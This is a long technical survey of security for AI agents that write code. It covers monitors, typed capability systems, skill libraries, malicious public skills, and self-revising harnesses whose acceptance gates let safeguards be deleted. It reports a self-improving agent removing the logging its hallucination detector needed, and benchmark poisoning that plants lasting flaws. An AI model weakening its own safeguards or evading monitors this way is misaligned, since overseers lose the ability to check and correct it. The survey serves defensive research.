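A monitor that checks each call has the actual order, amount and payee, but no information about later calls. If the teapots cost 80 dollars each, the shop's daily limit of 2,000 dollars allows 25 refunds and blocks the 26th. The limit caps the shop's loss, but 15 customers get no refund, and an employee has to work out which ones.

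The monitor works only if it is behind the functions the program calls. In Varda and Pai's design, the program runs in a sandbox with no internet access, and every tool function calls back to the harness, which holds the access tokens. The shop could have its harness run `allowed` on each of those calls. If the harness checked only the call that starts the program, `allowed` would receive a block of text, which would be hard to check for the same reason a shell command is.

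The interpreter can also pause the program partway. *QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language that separates internal code, which only computes, from external calls, which affect the world. In one mode, the interpreter runs the internal code as far as it can, collects every external call that is ready, and asks the user to approve them together. For the teapots, the manager would approve the search and then all 40 refunds, answering two prompts instead of 41. The shop could also have the harness total the refunds at that point and refuse the batch, which comes to 3,200 dollars, before anyone is paid.

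On two benchmarks, batching reduced prompts by 26% on average, because only about half of the programs had calls that could be grouped. On a research benchmark whose programs made many model calls, the reduction was 97%. These figures cover only programs that compiled and ran successfully. Fewer prompts may not lead to better decisions, since a manager could approve 40 refunds without reading the list.

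### A plan that nobody reads

Dantas and colleagues point out that checking a plan before execution requires the complete plan, while a run-time check can't cover actions the agent hasn't generated yet. When an agent issues refunds through separate tool calls, the fortieth refund isn't specified until the model requests it. A code action specifies that refund before the first one is issued, so Carey calls the code "a compact plan".

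The drawback is that each plan is new, so reviewing the teapot loop protects only one run, while reviewing `allowed` protects every later customer. Cloudflare creates a new sandbox for each program and discards the sandbox afterwards. In practice, only software can check a new program for every run.

Trusting the model to write safe code is a poor substitute for checking it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, found only one paper for its category on static analysis of agent-generated code. That paper tested agents on 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best combination of agent and model produced a correct and secure solution 23.8% of the time. Most code actions are much simpler than those tasks, so their failure rate is probably lower.

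Mathematics also limits what a checker can promise. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever issue a refund. Someone could give it this program, where X is any other program that issues no refunds:

```
run(X)
issue_refund(7, 80, original_card)
```

The refund happens only if X finishes, so the checker would also determine whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what a program will do. Any checker for a general-purpose language therefore has to reject some harmless programs, accept some harmful ones, or sometimes give no answer.

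*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured errors of this kind for shell commands. On 9,930 commands, a static check caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A more selective version lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. As with NeuroTaint, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if invalid commands were rare. Even a perfect validity check would pass a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder.

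### Smaller languages

Forbidding troublesome language features can make programs easier to check, as with CaMeL's restricted Python. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent rejects any program containing a `while` loop, a class or several other constructs, and allows only four standard libraries. If a program fails the check, it falls back on an ordinary search.

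This rule rejects harmless `while` loops along with endless ones. It would allow the `for` loop in the teapot program, whether 40 orders matched or 4,000. The list of banned constructs also omits ordinary function definitions, and a function can call itself, so the agent still needs the time limit in its sandbox.

Restricting the language an agent writes in need not make the agent much less accurate. Mell and colleagues have models write a subset of Python that leaves out features such as classes, and a translator then converts the program into QUASAR. On AgentDojo, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 64.5% for unrestricted Python. It rose to 67.7% when the translator returned its error messages to the model so that the model could correct the program before any of it ran.

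*Soteria* (2026) checks that a plan can't get stuck, that every possible run obeys the policy, and that each tool call satisfies the tool's precondition. The last check uses only what the plan has already established. Suppose `issue_refund` requires an amount above 0 and at most 100 dollars. A checker of this kind would reject the teapot loop even if every teapot cost 80 dollars, because nothing in the program says so. The model could fix this by adding a test, and could limit the total at the same time:

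```
paid = 0
for order in orders:
    if 0 < order.price <= 100 and paid + order.price <= 2000:
        issue_refund(order.id, order.price, order.payment_method)
        paid = paid + order.price
```

Each refund is now within the range. The variable `paid` starts at 0 and no step can take it above 2,000, so a verifier that handles loops could prove the limit for any number of matching orders. The proof covers only one run of this program. If the agent wrote two such programs on the same day, together they could pay out 4,000 dollars, so the shop would still need its daily monitor.

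The point at which the model writes the program also matters. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) recommends the code-then-execute pattern for web agents, partly because it allows an audit before any untrusted text arrives. Planted text could still mislead a model that the program calls, for example into approving a faulty code change.

### Types that track what code may do

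Many compilers check types, which describe the kind of value each part of a program handles. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental feature of the language Scala 3 to track capabilities as well. A capability is a value that code must hold to have some effect, such as a file handle for writing to a file. A function's type lists the capabilities that the function holds.

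Their system, TACIT, wraps secret data in a container that accepts only functions with no capabilities. If the shop wrapped its customers' addresses in this way, the compiler would treat these two lines differently:

```
addresses.map(a => country_of(a))           # accepted
addresses.map(a => send_email(a, "Hello"))  # rejected
```

The second function holds the capability to send email, so it could leak an address. A sandbox that let the agent both read addresses and send email could not distinguish the two cases.

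Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model in a project folder that contained secrets. The trials used planted instructions and openly malicious requests. No secret reached the agent's output when the containers were used. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. On a customer-service benchmark, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed a retry, and agents did slightly better than they did with ordinary tool calls.

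The usefulness results were less even on AgentDojo. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL. One attack succeeded in 1,926 trials, when an agent quoted hotel reviews that contained a planted recommendation. The types allowed this because the reviews were public.

TACIT does not prevent wrong answers, leaks through a program's running time, or harm from outside commands the program starts. For example, it would accept the teapot loop even if the manager had named the wrong month.

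*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same compiler feature for programs that can call the model again. The caller declares the type of result it expects, and the compiler checks each new program just before it runs. In one example, a program subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the caller expects a number. Python would change the balance before reaching the error, but LACUNA rejects the whole program, so the balance stays the same. This protection ends once a program starts, so if the 26th teapot refund fails, the first 25 have already gone out.

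With a DeepSeek model, the compiler rejected 8.6% of programs on research questions and 22.4% on retail tasks. Many rejections are presumably plain coding mistakes, so these rates don't measure how much harm the check prevented. The agent solved 58.8% of the retail tasks, compared with 80.9% for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call the overall result, 76.0% compared with 90.0%, on par, which seems generous. With a weaker model, rejections reached 89% on telecom tasks.

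Types also don't stop a program from calling the model, which writes another program that calls the model, and so on. LACUNA and JAZ both have an optional limit on how deeply these calls can nest. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) attaches such a limit to every agent call, along with the type of the result.

### Checking the order of effects

Some rules concern the order of actions, and a program can break them through a sub-agent. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, cite a case in the coding agent Goose, where a user's session required approval for sensitive tools but a sub-agent ran one without asking. Their language, ETAS, has the compiler work out every sequence of operations that a program might request, including through the functions and agents it calls, and compare those sequences with a rule. If the shop's rule is that a request for approval must come before any refund,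 there are three possible outcomes:

```
ask; refund every order                          proved
refund one order; ask                            rejected
if over 10 orders match, ask; refund every order  monitor needed
```

Some paths in the last program obey the rule and others break it, so the compiler accepts the program but keeps a monitor that blocks a refund unless the program has first requested approval. This avoids rejecting a program that may turn out to be harmless. The rule requires only the request, so the program must also check whether the manager approved. Checks on actual amounts and recipients still happen at run time. ETAS made no mistakes in tests of these rules, but Tan and colleagues wrote the test programs themselves.

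*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a broader result, which has been checked by machine: every program in a small language for agents, including programs that an agent generates and runs, respects certain limits on the flow of information. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone can learn from whether a program finishes. For example, a program could loop forever if a secret number is odd and stop if it is even, so anyone watching would learn which it is.

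## Libraries of skills and tools written by agents

A harness usually runs a code action once and discards it. But if the refund agent expects more faulty batches, it can save its program to reuse, and an auditor then has more code to review.

### From Voyager to SKILL.md

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools from them. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program for it. The harness runs the program in the game and returns any errors to GPT-4, which revises the program. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the harness stores the program under an embedding of its description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, the harness retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, and new programs can build on them.

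In a new world with unfamiliar tasks, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds of prompting on average. Without its skill library, it succeeded in two of three and needed 36 rounds. But making stone tools took 11 rounds with the library and 9 without it.

*EvoSkill* (2026) traces SKILL.md, the skill format most agents now use, back to Voyager's stored programs. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which gives a name and description, followed by instructions in any format. The folder may also hold scripts. At startup, the harness shows the model only the names and descriptions, and the model opens the full instructions when a task seems to match.

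Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills. OpenCode also searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills. People still wrote most skills in early 2026, according to *EvoSkill*, but by July two of the harnesses had agents that wrote them. In Gemini CLI, an agent extracts possible skills from past sessions and puts them in an inbox for a person to review. In Hermes, a background agent creates and edits skills after tasks finish. According to Nous Research's Hermes documentation, *Skills System*, the agent can modify or delete any skill in its main folder, and users can require approval for such changes.

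### How much saved skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. It also tested three of the combinations with skills the agent wrote itself before attempting each task, and their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently.

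Those agents wrote down procedures before solving anything, whereas Voyager saved a program only after it had worked. Agents do better when they can improve a skill first. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and optimises it automatically. The table compares its results on SkillsBench with those of Li and colleagues, both using the Codex harness:

| Skills available | GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | GPT-6 Luna (*Skill∞*) |
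|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Written by people | 66.5% | 56.4% |
| Written by the agent, not optimised | 35.5% | 42.9% |
| Optimised automatically | not tested | 60.7% |

Other results are mixed. *Learning by Doing* (2026) turns the verified successes of a strong model into skills for other models. On 97 banking tasks, the gains were statistically significant in four of eight combinations of model and effort setting. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that skills created by agents were better than no skills on one benchmark but worse than skills written by people.

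Even skills written by people lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, often because their procedures were too elaborate. Compact skills raised the success rate by 19.0 points on average, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7. Short skills are also easier for auditors to review.

### A refund routine that outlives its rules

Suppose the refund agent handles a batch of cracked teapots in March and saves this skill:

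```
SKILL.md
  name:         bulk-refund
  description:  Refund everyone who bought a faulty product.
  Find the orders with find_orders, then run refund_all.

scripts/refund_all
  for order in orders:
      issue_refund(order.id, order.price, order.payment_method)
```

In May the shop starts offering replacements and decides that a customer who accepts one gets no refund. In June a manager asks the agent to refund 24 cracked jugs at 50 dollars each. Nine of the buyers have already accepted replacements. The agent finds the skill and uses it to refund all 24, so the shop loses 450 dollars.

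| Step | Check | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the skill in March | Review, and a test on sample orders | No, because the skill is correct |
| The shop changes its rule in May | The March test, run again | No, because its expected results follow the old rule |
| The agent chooses the skill in June | Match between task and description | No, because the description matches well |
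| The script requests each refund | `allowed` | Only if the shop has added the new rule there |
| An auditor reads the trace | Comparison with the current rules | Yes, but the money has gone |

Every refund is under 100 dollars and goes to the right card, and the total of 1,200 dollars is within the daily limit. If the new rule appears only in the prompt, the model might detect the conflict before it runs the script. Once the script starts, though, it loops through the orders without calling the model, so the model cannot stop at the ninth customer with a new jug.

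A coded rule in `allowed` is the best protection, because it applies to every refund, however old the skill is. The shop could also record which version of its refund policy each skill was written for, and have the harness withhold the skill after a policy change until someone reviews it. That would catch this error in May, but someone would also have to review many skills that the change doesn't affect.

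### How libraries decay

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a tool that uses a language model to extract the assumptions a skill depends on, such as a package version or a web address. It ignores incidental mentions, such as a version number in a comment, but extracts the same number from an installation command. Checks that treated every mention as important raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases, and with the best model it found 76% of the real changes.

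SkillGuard also helped a model repair outdated skills. The model fixed 78% of skills in one round when SkillGuard identified the broken assumption, compared with 10% when it was told only that a skill was out of date. Repairs were mostly judged by whether the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't show that the repaired skills work.

A tool like this could detect a skill that still mentioned a 100-dollar cap after the shop lowered it to 50. It would probably miss the rule about replacements, because the March skill has no statement about replacements to compare with the new policy.

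Agents can also damage a library by maintaining it. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that kept changing a rule for reading numbers from documents to suit the latest example. The agent first changed the rule to keep units such as "mg", and later to drop units that the question had already given. In another case, repeated edits left a spreadsheet skill 2,930 words long, with 50 rules, some about particular cells in old spreadsheets. Other edits overwrote useful instructions.

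*SkillOps* (2026) calls such problems "skill technical debt" and also includes duplicate skills and missing checks. Each skill may still work on its own, but the agent becomes more likely to choose the wrong one. Nous Research says that Hermes's maintenance process, the Curator, tracks use, archives skills and has a model review the ones that agents wrote. Someone would also have to test the model's judgement in those reviews.

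### Malicious skills in public registries

Agents also use skills written by strangers. Li and colleagues counted about two million in public collections in spring 2026, though some appear in more than one collection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills from two registries, neither of which vetted its listings. Static analysis, with a language model to read the instructions, flagged 4,287. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the skills examined. The true number may be higher, because the researchers didn't run the unflagged skills and limited each run to a minute.

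Some of the malicious skills contained code that stole credentials or ran programs from elsewhere, and others contained instructions that manipulated the agent. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Scanning code and text without running anything was much less precise. Of the purely static methods that Liu and colleagues compared, the best was right in at most 1.1% of its reports. *MalSkills* (2026) did better on about 150,000 skills from seven registries, where reviewers confirmed 400 of its 620 reports. Of the malicious skills it found, 262 were in three registries that claimed to have security checks.

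Scanners look more precise on benchmarks than in practice because malicious skills are far more common in benchmarks. In one collection used by *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), about half of the 7,944 entries are malicious. Removing a malicious skill may not keep it off a registry. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious listings on the registry ClawHub and observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names.

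### What carries over from package management

Ordinary programs also depend on packages from strangers. One way developers manage the risk is version pinning, which means recording the exact version of each package so that an update can't change the program unnoticed. The SKILL.md format doesn't require a version number, but a harness can add its own protection. Hermes records a content hash for skills from outside, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. specification.website's *Agent Skills Discovery* describes a draft standard, led by Cloudflare, that would publish a fingerprint with every skill.

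Pinning would stop a publisher from swapping a reviewed skill for a harmful one. It would not have helped with the jugs, because the problem there was that the bulk refund skill had not changed. A pinned instruction may also produce different behavior when the model changes, whereas a pinned package runs in much the same way on every computer with the same software.

Publishers can also sign packages so users can verify who released them. Signatures would make it harder to imitate a brand, provided users check whose signature it is. They are less informative when an agent is the author. Suppose a customer's email contains planted instructions, and the refund agent includes them in a skill. The shop's signature on the skill would be genuine, and every later session that opened it would receive the attacker's text from a source the shop trusts. An auditor would need a record of what the agent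 had read before it wrote the skill.

A bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can quickly find every product containing a faulty one. Such a list can cover a skill's scripts, but the skill's instructions may also include steps that use a particular website or command. Fan and colleagues note that tools which read only declared dependencies miss these websites and commands. A Codex skill can declare the tool servers it needs, and Codex can install them automatically, so approving one skill may bring in other companies' tools.

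The last practice is review before publication. The official skill validator checks the header and the naming rules but not the instructions, so it would accept the outdated refund skill. Hermes scans outside skills before installation and can quarantine them. It also rescans skills in a project folder whenever they change, because a user who trusts a project once will keep receiving updates to it.

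Reviewers can analyse and test a skill's script like other code, but its prose is as hard to review as any other prompt. The format also has an experimental field in which the author lists tools that should run without the user's approval. A harness that honours this field lets the skill's author loosen the permission layer, so the shop should ignore the field for `issue_refund`.

### Safe skills that combine badly

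Suppose one skill lets the shop's agent read customer records to write a sales report, and another lets it send files to a supplier. Each is reasonable alone, but an agent with both can send customer records to the supplier.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common such pairs are. They defined ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and using the network. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 651 contained none of these combinations, and those 651 form 211,575 pairs. An automatic check flagged 22.25% of the pairs. When people examined a sample, only about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks, which suggests that roughly 4% of all the pairs are risky. Even at that rate, twenty skills chosen at random from the 651 would form 190 pairs, about eight of them risky.

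Whether an agent misuses a pair of skills depends heavily on the model. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials, while Opus 4.7 stopped after the download and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often with no skills installed. This supports the model-first view. It also suggests that checking pairs is less useful for an agent with a shell, which can already read files and use the network, than for one that gets those abilities only from its skills.

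One skill's output can also affect how an agent uses another skill. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested chains of individually harmless skills linked in this way, and counted a failure only if the test environment changed. When one skill found a target and another could act on it, 33.6% of trials ended in harm, compared with almost none when the agent had either skill alone. In a different test, agents approved 27.0% of risky requests when given advice from an earlier skill, up from 15.7% without it.

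The refund agent could make the same mistake. A fraud-checking skill might output "no sign of fraud on this account", and the agent might treat that as approval for a refund. Reviewing either skill alone would not reveal the problem, since the sentence is true and the refund skill correctly requires approval first. The shop can prevent this by making `allowed` accept approval only from a button pressed by a staff member.

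## When agents write and revise their own harness

A skill extends what an agent can do without changing the harness that loads it. Coding agents now write much of the harness too. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026), which draws on a securities filing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) notes that Claude Code writes much of its own later versions, though people review them.

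An auditor can review, analyse and test agent-written code like any other code, but there is much more of it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and the work took about three and a half months, with one engineer driving most of it. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 333 eight-hour days to read the program once, more than four times as long as the rebuild took. Tests can make up some of the difference in a rebuild, because the old program can serve as a test oracle for the new one, but it can't do so for new features.

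### Review when output doubles

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The study attributes a roughly 1.5-fold rise to developers' own use of AI tools, but does not establish how much of the rest was due to AI.

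The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

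Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

A revert happens when somebody notices damage and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Suppose a coding agent edits the refund agent's `allowed` function so that it refuses every refund. Customers complain within the hour, and the shop reverts the edit. If the agent instead removes the check on the payee, honest customers still get their money on the right card and nobody complains. The shop might not discover the change until someone exploits it. The revert rate would count the first mistake but miss the second, even though the second matters far more to a security audit.

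The flat revert rate in this study is therefore good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious breakage. But it is little help in judging whether reviewers would have caught a missing permission check, and with fewer people reading the code, fewer are likely to notice one later. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found no excess of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, but they warn that both measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

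Open-source projects have similar gaps in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Automated reviewers don't necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers who adopted GitHub's AI reviewer then handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each.

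Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing the people as well as the code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and question those responsible, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would stop developing it until they could. They would not have to explain a neural network's internals beyond what the field understands. The audits would cover only a sample of the work, so they could keep up with a large volume of code.

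Bodkin and colleagues offer no trial results, but the problem they describe seems real. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Their audit would catch a team that had approved `allowed` without reading it, but it might miss one that understood every line and had never thought of negative refunds.

### Revision without a reviewer

Some systems remove the human reviewer altogether. An agent proposes an edit to its own harness, and a test called an acceptance gate decides whether to keep it:

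```
repeat:
    edit  = agent.propose(harness, records_of_past_runs)
    child = apply(edit, harness)
    if gate(child, harness, batch_of_tasks):
        harness = child
```

Suppose the shop lets its refund agent revise itself and scores each version by the share of customers who leave satisfied. The agent proposes deleting the payee check. Customers who want refunds sent to a different account are now satisfied too, so the score rises and the gate accepts the edit. The score doesn't measure the fraud that the check was meant to prevent.

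An early version of the idea set a much stricter condition for accepting changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why requiring such a proof is impractical for agents. For instance, whether an extra testing tool helps depends on the task and how the model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

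The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead of proofs. It began with one coding agent that had a shell, a file editor and a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one. The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. People wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the agents could not change them.

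Liu and Long (2026) point out in *Masked Erosion* that the Darwin Gödel Machine once removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's checking functions from the agent, but the logging was in code the agent could edit. Without the logs, the detector could not compare the agent's claims with what had happened.

Later systems let agents edit more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a successor that can also rewrite its own revision procedure. Live-SWE-agent, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), writes new tools while working on a task, so there is no pause between versions for a person to review them.

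The checks a revised harness must pass vary widely. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), agents edited the harness they were running on, starting from 49 lines. A new version had to stay within a limit on added lines and complete one run with a fake model, but it did not have to score better than the old one. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had grown to 430 lines after five rounds. On unseen tasks, the final harnesses of GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scored about 5 percentage points higher than the starting harness, while the one that the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself scored lower.

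Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, used bug-fixing tasks to compare a loose and a strict process for revising a harness. In the loose process, a model rewrote a 142-line harness all at once. In the strict process, it changed one module at a time, and each change had to work on separate validation tasks and stay under a cost limit. The strict process rejected an edit that raised the maximum number of turns from 12 to 18, because the edited harness solved fewer validation tasks and cost too much. On 40 new tasks, the loose version solved 17 and the strict version 16, but the strict version used about a tenth as many tokens. The experiment measured success and cost but didn't check whether safeguards remained in place, so a harness that had lost one could have done just as well.

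### Safeguards that hide one another

So and colleagues studied what gates do to safeguards that overlap. In their main environment, built on AppWorld, an agent works for one user and keeps notes of login details. In some tasks, the note for an app contains another person's working credentials, which the agent never needs. The starting harness has four written safeguards against using them:

| Safeguard | What it adds | Enough by itself? |
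|---|---|---|
| AUTH | The owner's name on every note | Yes |
| VERIFY | Use noted credentials only if they match the user's own | Yes |
| PROFILE | Check whose account it is after logging in | No |
| CAUTION | Never act on another person's account | No |

The last column is for the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. So and colleagues measured how often the agent misused credentials with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards, and called a combination protected if the rate was at most 5%. The margin of a protected harness is the fewest further deletions that would expose harm:

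```
margin(harness) = smallest number of safeguards whose deletion
                  raises the harm rate above 5%
```

The starting harness has a margin of 2. AUTH and VERIFY can each prevent nearly all misuse without the other, but deleting both exposes the harm.

The first of those deletions is masked, because another safeguard hides its effect. A gate that tests the new harness is unlikely to detect it. A typical batch in the study had 40 tasks, about four of which contained someone else's credentials. Even if a masked deletion raised misuse from zero to the full 5%, four such tasks would reveal it only about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The average increase that So and colleagues measured was 1.6%, which four tasks would reveal about 6% of the time.

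The experiments consisted of 411 revision loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, each round selected one of the remaining safeguards at random for deletion, and the gate either allowed or blocked the deletion. In the other 18, a model rewrote the harness freely.

The simplest gate, the greedy gate, accepts an edit if the new harness solves more tasks in the batch than the old one. Luck plays a large part in this comparison. When So and colleagues compared harnesses with identical copies of themselves, a greedy gate accepted the copy about 40% of the time. In the credential environment, it accepted 48% of proposed deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. The final harnesses were also no better at harmless new tasks, solving 36% of them compared with 40% for the original.

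A stricter gate uses a significance test and accepts an edit only if chance alone would produce an improvement that large less than 5% of the time. It accepted 4% of the deletions, and none of its six loops lost protection.

### Why larger batches can delete more

The significance test works well when a safeguard does not hinder the agent, because any apparent gain from deleting it is luck, but it works badly when the safeguard slows the agent down. In a simulated service studied by So and colleagues, an agent cleared old entries and had to avoid deleting any still in use. It had only three steps per task, and checks such as asking the owner first used up steps it needed. DeepSeek solved 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Removing safeguards therefore brought a real gain, and 7 of 12 loops lost protection despite the significance test.

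So and colleagues give an approximation for the probability that such a gate accepts a deletion:

```
P(accept) ≈ Φ( g × √n / σ − 1.645 )
```

Here g is the average gain in success from the deletion, n is the number of tasks in the batch, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two harnesses on a single task. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.645 is the threshold for a 5% test. Suppose deleting a safeguard raises success by 15 percentage points, so g = 0.15, and σ = 0.5:

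```
n = 20:    Φ(1.34 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.30) ≈ 0.38
n = 40:    Φ(1.90 − 1.645) = Φ(0.25)  ≈ 0.60
n = 120:   Φ(3.29 − 1.645) = Φ(1.64)  ≈ 0.95
```

A larger batch makes the gate more likely to delete the safeguard, even though larger batches usually indicate more careful testing. The test measures whether the agent completes more tasks without the safeguard. It does, and more data makes this easier to establish. If the deletion brought no gain, g would be zero and the probability of deletion would stay at 5% for any batch size.

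Small batches also give little protection, because a loop can propose the same deletion again. With 20 tasks per batch, each proposal has a 0.62 chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of three independent proposals succeeds is 1 − 0.62³, or about 0.76.

The experiments were consistent with the direction of this result. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20-task batches kept their protection, while all six with 40-task batches lost it. Loops with 120-task batches also deleted safeguards that lowered the rate by only 3 points, but those batches reused tasks from a pool of 60, so the exact threshold is doubtful.

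So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before running the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, and most of the rest held in part. The researchers planted most of the deletions themselves, so the loops measure what gates let through when an edit threatens a safeguard, not how often real systems propose such edits. When a model revised the harness freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often loosened the checks inside one.

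### A harness that was safe for one model

One of the gates also rejected an edit if the new harness caused harm on any task in the batch where the old one hadn't. In one loop, this gate accepted the deletion of PROFILE, AUTH and CAUTION, leaving only VERIFY. The final harness still looked safe with DeepSeek, which misused credentials in 2.5% of runs. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused credentials in 57.5% of runs when So and colleagues ran it with the same harness.

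AUTH and VERIFY were interchangeable for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on AUTH, the owner's name on the note. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs with AUTH and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 runs without AUTH. The deleted safeguards had been redundant for the model that the gate tested, but not for the next model.

A shop that switched to a cheaper model could have the same problem, but the 57.5% figure is an extreme case. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks in this environment, so few people would choose it for such work. With two stronger models, the same harness misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. In a customer-service benchmark, deleting the policy's sentences on identity checks and confirmation changed violation rates by at most 5 percentage points.

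So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times unmodified. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA rewrote another part of the text to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek followed the rules anyway. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. A reviewer who checked only whether the safety rules were still present would have approved both rewritten harnesses.

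### Flaws that survive revision

Ken Thompson described a related problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He imagined changing a compiler so that it secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the login program. A second change made the compiler add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The attacker could then delete both changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone reading the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler would produce another compromised compiler. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself.

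A self-revising agent resembles this compiler because each version writes the next. Roesner and Kohno found that someone without access to such an agent's code or model could plant a lasting flaw in it by contaminating the benchmark it uses to evaluate itself. Some agents wrote insecure habits into their own instructions or tools, then repeated them on similar ordinary tasks outside the benchmark. The flaw often remained after further revision on clean benchmarks, and the defences the researchers tried only partly worked.

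The attack is less reliable than Thompson's. Several attempts failed, and the result depended on the model and on how the agent revised itself. The attack failed at first on the Darwin Gödel Machine because its instructions called for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. It worked after Roesner and Kohno changed one of the prompts. An auditor also has an advantage over the readers of Thompson's compiler, because the flaw is in instructions and tools that a person can open and read, though this only helps if someone reads them.

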